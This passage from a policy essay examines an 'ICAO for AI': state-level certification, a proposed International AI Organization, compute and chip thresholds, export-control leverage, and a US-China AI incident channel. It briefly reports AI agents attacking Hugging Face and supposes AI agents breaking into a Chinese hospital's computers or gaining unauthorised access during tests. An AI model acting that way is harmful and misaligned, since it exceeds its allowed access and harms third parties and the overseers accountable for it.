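1. The member states agree on minimum standards through ICAO. A state that departs from a standard has to tell ICAO how its own rules differ.
2. Each state writes the standards into its own law, and certifies the aircraft on its register and the people who fly them.
3. Other states recognise those certificates, as long as the rules behind them are at least as strict as ICAO's minimum.
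4. ICAO audits each state's oversight and publishes the results.
5. Each state decides for itself what to do about a country that does badly.

*International Governance of Civilian AI* (Trager, Harack and colleagues, 2023) explains that ICAO's auditors can report a "Significant Safety Concern" if a state may be unable to oversee its airlines, airports, aircraft or air traffic services properly. ICAO can't punish the state, but the FAA can restrict its airlines. In May 2021 the FAA decided that Mexico's oversight fell short. Mexican airlines could keep their existing US flights but couldn't add new ones until September 2023, when the FAA found that Mexico had fixed the problems. Because the FAA was judging the government, the restriction applied to careful and careless Mexican airlines alike and gave them all a reason to want a better regulator.

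This recognition covers visiting aircraft but not designs sold abroad, though the FAA and EASA have agreed to rely on much of each other's certification work. The 737 MAX strained that trust. EASA did its own review and cleared the aircraft in January 2021, two months after the FAA. Chinese airlines did not carry passengers on it again until January 2023.

ICAO sets minimum standards and checks whether national regulators apply them, but it does not certify aircraft. An "ICAO for AI" that faithfully copied it would do the same and would not test models itself. At the moment it would have few regulators to check. The United States had been certifying aircraft for almost 20 years before the Chicago conference, but in 2026 it still has no AI regulator that can refuse to approve a model.

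### Certifying governments instead of models

Trager and colleagues, mostly academics with two co-authors from Microsoft, worked out the fullest AI version of this system. It would work as follows:

1. Governments with advanced AI industries set up their own regulators and help other countries to do the same.
2. A group of states founds an International AI Organization (IAIO), which develops minimum standards with those regulators.
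3. The IAIO examines each state's laws and whether the state can enforce them. It certifies the state if both are good enough, and leaves companies and models to the national regulator.
4. Certified states ban imports of goods if AI from an uncertified state played a part in making them.
5. They also refuse to export specialised chips and other inputs to uncertified states.

The standards could require each state to issue three kinds of licence. The first would cover developing and deploying any model trained with more than, for example, 10^24 FLOP, a hundredth of the threshold in *Certified Safe*. The second would cover the companies that train such models. The third would cover data centres with more than about 1,000 advanced chips. These data centres would have to account for every chip they bought and refuse to serve unlicensed developers.

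These thresholds fit together fairly well. If each chip does 4 × 10^14 useful operations a second, a plausible rate for Nvidia's H100, a data centre with 1,000 of them would reach 10^24 FLOP in about a month:

10^24 ÷ (1,000 × 4 × 10^14) = 2.5 × 10^6 seconds ≈ 29 days

The cleverest part of the plan is its enforcement. Governments that sign a treaty often fail to punish those who break it, because punishment damages trade and goodwill and each government hopes another will do it. Under the stronger version of the plan, a state could keep its certificate only if its own law contained the import and export bans. The bans would then apply automatically, and governments would have to act together to avoid them. But the whole agreement could collapse if one or two large markets left.

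The import ban would be hard to apply. Customs officers can stop an uncertified aircraft part, but they can't tell from inspecting a car whether an unlicensed model wrote some of its software. Trager and colleagues accept that software is harder to control than physical goods and expect export controls to adapt. A ban on selling access to models from uncertified states would be easier to enforce, but it would catch less.

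Even without any bans, recognizing other countries' reviews would save a lot of work. By the earlier estimate, a government evaluator would need 64 specialists to review the models of five developers. If ten countries each repeated those reviews, they would need 640 specialists in total, and most countries couldn't find their 64. Friendly governments could agree to accept each other's results, but weapons-related tests would be harder to agree on, because a state would have to trust a classified test it wasn't allowed to see.

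### What governments were asking for in 2026

AI came up in almost two-thirds of the leaders' speeches at the UN General Assembly in September 2026, according to an internal UN report cited by Regroup Playbook. Germany and Singapore proposed mandatory testing and incident reporting, and Türkiye wanted a UN convention. More than 30 countries, led by Finland and Norway, backed a declaration calling for AI to remain under human control and for a study of whether AI needs a new institution. That summer, Amodei had supported a "global standards body" and Bill Gates a new global organisation.

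Governments have so far agreed on much less. The UN has launched a Global Dialogue on AI Governance, open to every country, and a scientific panel to gather evidence. Neither sets standards that developers must meet.

Regroup Playbook proposes an ICAO for AI that copies the bargain struck in Chicago. All countries would work together on safety rules and compatible standards, and leave export controls and access to computing power to bilateral deals and smaller coalitions. The essay states that national regulators enforce the rules in aviation. It also proposes that companies be able to report honest mistakes without the reports being used against them in court.

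An AI body that left chip controls to others would probably be easier to negotiate than Trager and colleagues' plan, but it would give up the plan's strongest means of enforcement. The delegates in Chicago could leave fares out of the safety rules because nobody needed fares to enforce them. The AI body would depend on persuasion and on whatever its members chose to do with its findings. It could still be useful, because even an agreement on what counts as an AI incident would let countries compare their records.

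Amodei's June essay proposes starting with a smaller group, a coalition of democracies that would share chips with each other, deny them to adversaries and gradually admit other countries that meet its standards. International aviation rules also began without one of the great powers, since the Soviet Union stayed away from the Chicago conference and joined ICAO only in 1970. But a Soviet airliner on a domestic route put few foreigners at risk, while an unsafe model from a country outside the coalition could spread to computers worldwide within a day.

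### An aircraft has to land

The FAA has power over Mexican airlines because their aircraft must land at American airports to earn money there. A company can offer a hosted model in a country without physically entering it, but the country's government can sometimes still set conditions for access. In March 2023, Italy's privacy regulator ordered OpenAI to stop processing Italians' data, and the company blocked ChatGPT in Italy. It restored the service four weeks later with clearer privacy notices and an age check. People in Italy could get around the block by disguising their location, but OpenAI made the changes because it wanted its Italian customers back.

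Market access is therefore a fair substitute for landing rights when a developer sells to the public or to large companies. It hardly works on a developer that gives its model away, or on a government laboratory that has no customers.

The country a hosted model comes from often has the most power over it. When the United States imposed export controls on Fable 5 and Mythos 5, users in every other country lost access too, and their governments had no say. In aviation, each country that receives flights decides for itself. Britain stopped flights to the Egyptian resort of Sharm el-Sheikh in 2015, after a Russian airliner that had taken off from there crashed in the Sinai desert.

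States also want different things from AI. A government that neglects aviation safety gains little and puts its own citizens on the unsafe aircraft. It may think differently about AI if it expects faster development to bring military or economic power. Suppose that skipping tests brings a country a fixed benefit and creates some chance of a disaster. A government that counts only its own losses will skip them if

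benefit > probability of disaster × damage × share of the damage at home

A government whose country would suffer only a tenth of the damage will tolerate ten times the risk it would accept if its country suffered all of it. Trager and colleagues make the related point that the interests of the five permanent members of the UN Security Council are much closer together on aviation and nuclear power than on AI.

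Haste isn't obviously in a country's interest, though. OpenAI's agents attacked Hugging Face, another American company, and a government that releases an unsafe model may be the first to be harmed by it. Agreement would be easier if more leaders believed that haste could hurt their own countries.

### Chips as leverage

Chips are the best physical substitute for an aircraft on a runway, because a handful of companies make the most advanced ones and inspectors can count them. The 1,000-chip data centre would need almost eight years to reach 10^26 FLOP, so a country that can't get chips in large numbers will struggle to train a frontier model. But it needs far fewer chips to run a model that somebody else has published.

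The United States already restricts chip sales to China. On 16 November 2026, the Commerce Department tightened the limits, including those on overseas data centres where Chinese companies rent computing power. The Straits Times' *Trump, Xi agreed that military AI decisions should involve humans, Bessent says* reports that Nvidia's H200 is the most advanced chip China can buy with a licence. Scott Bessent, the Treasury Secretary, said China had ordered few H200s because it was trying to build its own chips. He thought China was probably many years behind.

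These controls put little pressure on China to make its models safer, because the United States isn't offering to lift them in return. Mexico, by contrast, got its rating back by improving its oversight. Bessent describes the American lead as the best defence against dangerous Chinese models, and a country that wants to keep its lead has no reason to sell better chips to a rival, even one with excellent safety rules. Trager and colleagues also expected that certification alone would not be enough for a country to get chips. The threat of withholding American chips will weaken each year as China builds its own chip industry.

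Access to chips could be more effective leverage with countries that aren't rivals. A state in the Gulf or South-East Asia that wants a large data centre might well accept inspections in return for a reliable supply of chips.

### The channel between Washington and Beijing

The United States and China held their first official talks on AI risk in Geneva on 14 May 2024. Brookings' *How the US and China can cooperate to reduce urgent AI risks* says the two sides were badly matched because the Americans sent technical experts while the Chinese delegation included political and foreign policy officials. That November, Presidents Biden and Xi affirmed that humans should control any decision to use nuclear weapons. The Geneva channel then lapsed when the American administration changed, and Asia Society's *A Pragmatic Roadmap for the Bureaucratic Complexities* describes the episode as an instructive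 precedent.

Trump and Xi agreed in May 2026 to start again, and in September they announced a dialogue on AI's risks and benefits, along with a separate channel for incidents. ChinaTechNews.com's *U.S. And China Vow Greater Cooperation On AI* (2026) quotes both governments' texts, which are nearly identical except that the American one refers to "super intelligence", Trump's preferred name for AI. The White House gave no date for opening the channel. It also did not specify which incidents would justify using it or what each side would tell the other, according to InfoCom's *ΗΠΑ και Κίνα συμφώνησαν σε κανάλι επικοινωνίας για περιστατικά ΤΝ* (2026).

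On 10 November, Bessent said he expected the United States and China to exchange methods for testing advanced models before release (The Straits Times, *US and China should stay clear-eyed on AI cooperation and competition*, 2026). That would be a modest first step towards common standards. Trump and Xi met in Shenzhen nine days later and, by Bessent's account, agreed that no major military operation should begin without human involvement. The understanding didn't appear in any written statement (VOA, *US, China leaders agree on human control of military SI*), and neither government has explained how it would work (Udinmwen, *Trump and Xi agreed to keep humans in charge of military AI*, 2026). It is unclear from coverage of the summit whether the dialogue's November round took place. During the trip, Trump also rejected "any form of globalist regulation" of AI.

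A Chinese researcher whose views aisafetychina summarises thinks a sweeping agreement is unrealistic and would prefer work on a few shared dangers. One is that a government could mistake a malfunctioning AI system for a deliberate attack. An incident channel between the United States and China could help prevent that mistake even if they agreed on nothing else. If American AI agents broke into a Chinese hospital's computer systems during a test, a prompt call might prevent retaliation.

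Aviation has a much older version of such a channel. ICAO's rules require the country where an airliner crashes to notify the country where it was designed, which can then send investigators. When a Boeing 737 crashed in southern China in March 2022, killing all 132 people on board, NTSB staff travelled there to help. Three years later, China still had not published a final report, so even a well-established duty to cooperate doesn't guarantee openness.

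The AI channel needs a good deal of work before it can be used. Paul Triolo, a specialist in Chinese technology policy quoted in VOA's *US, China plan AI incident channel*, says each government would first have to make its own AI companies report serious incidents. The two would then have to agree on how serious an incident must be before they tell each other, and probably assign technical staff. He suggests that an AI agent's unauthorised access to computers in either country would be likely to trigger a notification. No federal law required OpenAI to tell the government about the attack on Hugging Face. Until Congress passes a reporting law, American officials who want to warn Beijing will depend largely on what companies choose to tell them.
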